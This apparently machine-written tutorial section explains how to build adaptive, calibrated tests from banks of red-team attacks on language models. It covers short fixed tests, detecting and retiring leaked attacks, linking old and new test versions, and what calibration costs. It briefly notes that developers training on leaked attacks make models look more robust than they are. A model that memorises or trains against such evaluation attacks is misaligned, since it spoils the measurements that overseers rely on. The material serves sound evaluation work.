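The model has a 72% chance of resisting all 30 attacks. If it does, the software will estimate its robustness at about 2.0 under the usual prior, the same estimate it would give a model at θ = 6 with a perfect score. Only stronger attacks could reliably distinguish the two models.

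Comparing a test set with the full benchmark won't reveal attacks that are missing from both. The 51-item test in the table closely reproduces the Anthropic collection's ranking, so it also has the same ceiling.

### Choosing a fixed short test

Some evaluators prefer to give every model the same short test, which is simpler to run and makes results easier to compare. Spagliardi and colleagues tried several ways of choosing one. The simplest method adds up each item's information across the calibration models and keeps the items with the highest totals. This can select redundant items that all measure the same models well. On the Anthropic collection, a 51-item test chosen this way had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the full benchmark.

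The method described earlier, which repeatedly adds the item that most reduces the total standard error, raised the correlation to 0.87. Its balanced version, which draws on each quarter of the difficulty range in turn, reached 0.89. On this benchmark, avoiding duplicate information therefore mattered much more than forcing an even spread.

Balancing still helped on SafetyBench with more than 3,000 items, as it had in the short test reported earlier. It raised the correlation from 0.82 to 0.91, though random selection still did better. When the discrimination estimates are poor, balancing may act as a safeguard by making the procedure use items it would otherwise leave out.

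The evaluator can combine the two approaches by choosing the most informative attacks within each of her nine cells. This guarantees some strong attacks in every category, because she set the bands in advance.

Fixed tests can be very short if each measures one attribute. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three 25-item tests, for refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The tests ranked new models much as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89, compared with 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87 for random items. The improvement is large only for truthfulness. A developer can also spoil a fixed test this short by training on only 25 items, a weakness the correlations don't reflect.

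### Leaked and retired attacks

Attacks lose their value once developers have trained models to resist them. Keeping the attack bank private helps, but anyone who tests a hosted model sends the attacks to its provider. Adaptive tests make this worse because they reuse the most informative attacks. If every test starts at θ = 0 and selects attacks by the same rule, every model gets the same first attack.

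Exam designers measure how often questions are reused with the exposure rate, which is the share of test-takers who see a given question, and with the overlap between two people's tests. *CodeGENCAT* (2026), a system for adaptive programming tests, reports an average overlap of 25.33% between two students after five questions. A red-team test can limit exposure by choosing at random among several attacks that are almost equally informative, though this makes the results slightly less precise.

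In *S2A3*, Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this for the Duolingo English Test, with an adjustable setting that trades measurement efficiency against the security of the question bank. Their system also calibrates new questions during real tests, because they consider separate trials slow, expensive and risky. It gives test-takers some questions whose difficulty is still uncertain, which count less toward the score until more people have answered them.

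Red teamers could add a few uncalibrated attacks to every evaluation, as language exams do with new questions. Calibration would be much slower, since a popular language exam has a steady stream of test-takers, while evaluators may see only a few new models a month.

To find leaked attacks, evaluators can look for ones that newer models resist more often than the models' robustness predicts. Suppose an attack should succeed half the time against each of ten new models, and all ten resist it. If the results are independent, this has about a one in 1,000 chance of happening, so a bank of 200 attacks that haven't leaked would produce an average of about 0.2 such cases by chance. Evaluators should estimate robustness from unpublished attacks, or leaks will distort those estimates too.

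When evaluators retire a leaked attack, they have to replace it with one from the same cell. Otherwise, the strong cells will gradually empty, because developers have the most reason to train against the attacks that beat their models. Retired attacks remain useful as public examples, and keeping their old difficulty values lets other researchers check earlier results.

### Linking old and new versions

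After enough replacements, evaluators have a new test, which they usually link to the old one by keeping some attacks in both versions. Suppose 20 shared attacks have an average difficulty of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 on the old scale, but an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 when the new version is calibrated separately. To convert new difficulties to the old scale, the evaluators multiply by 1.25 (1/0.8) and add 1.125, so that the shared attacks have the same average and standard deviation in both sets of values. A new attack with a difficulty (b) of 1 then has a difficulty of about 2.4 on the old scale. The evaluators also divide discriminations by 1.25.

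The method fails if the shared attacks have leaked. If training has made all 20 of them one unit easier on the new scale, the conversion will place every new attack and every new model 1.25 units too high. Models that have only learned to resist those 20 attacks will then appear far more robust.

Shared attacks also have to work the same way in both versions. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used 40 shared prompts to link ten languages, which raises a similar problem. The study tested its method for selecting those prompts on simulated data, where the prompts that changed difficulty between languages were known, and counted how many of them the method wrongly selected. Evaluators could run a similar simulation before relying on a link between two versions of an attack set.

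Another option is to run the same models on both versions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links separately calibrated parts of a benchmark this way, by matching the average and spread of the models' abilities. It notes that this is rarely practical with people, who can't answer every question. Models with downloadable weights work especially well because they don't remember the old test, as people do, and can't change without notice, as hosted models can.

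The models used to link two versions of a test set have to be varied. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the research organisation METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. If every system's result had changed by the same factor, the line linking the two versions on a logarithmic scale would have a slope of 1. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, so no single correction factor would work. The paper recommends choosing shared items or systems in advance, from several model families and from across the old score range.

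### When calibration pays for itself

Calibrating the evaluator's 100 attacks on 50 models takes 5,000 responses. The much larger calibration by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed about a million. Adaptive tests reduce the total number of responses only if they are used on enough new models. Calibrating HarmBench's 400 items on 77 models required 30,800 responses. A 17-item adaptive test saves 383 responses per new model, so it takes about 80 new models to save as many responses as the calibration used.

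The same rule holds whenever the short test is a small fraction of the full one, so the number of new models has to be roughly the number in the panel. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend these methods for benchmarks that many models will take, and advise running the full set for one-off evaluations. Calibration is easier to justify when a leaderboard has already collected the panel's responses, or when human judges make each response expensive to score. It also shows which cells are empty, which may make it worthwhile even if nobody runs a short test.

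Evaluators can save money by using published estimates, such as the calibration that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released. Sun and colleagues have published difficulties for all 25 of their capability benchmarks and expanded versions of four mathematics contests. BenchFill and human reviewers enlarged one contest from 40 problems to 80 and the other three from 30 each to between 50 and 53.

Other fields have question banks with difficulties estimated from human responses. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests models with one such bank, 2,815 medical questions from a Chinese national examination centre. Red teamers can't use human responses this way, because an attack's difficulty depends on how models respond to it. They can reuse published difficulties for existing attacks, but when they write a new attack to fill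 a gap, they have to test it on a panel of models to estimate its difficulty.
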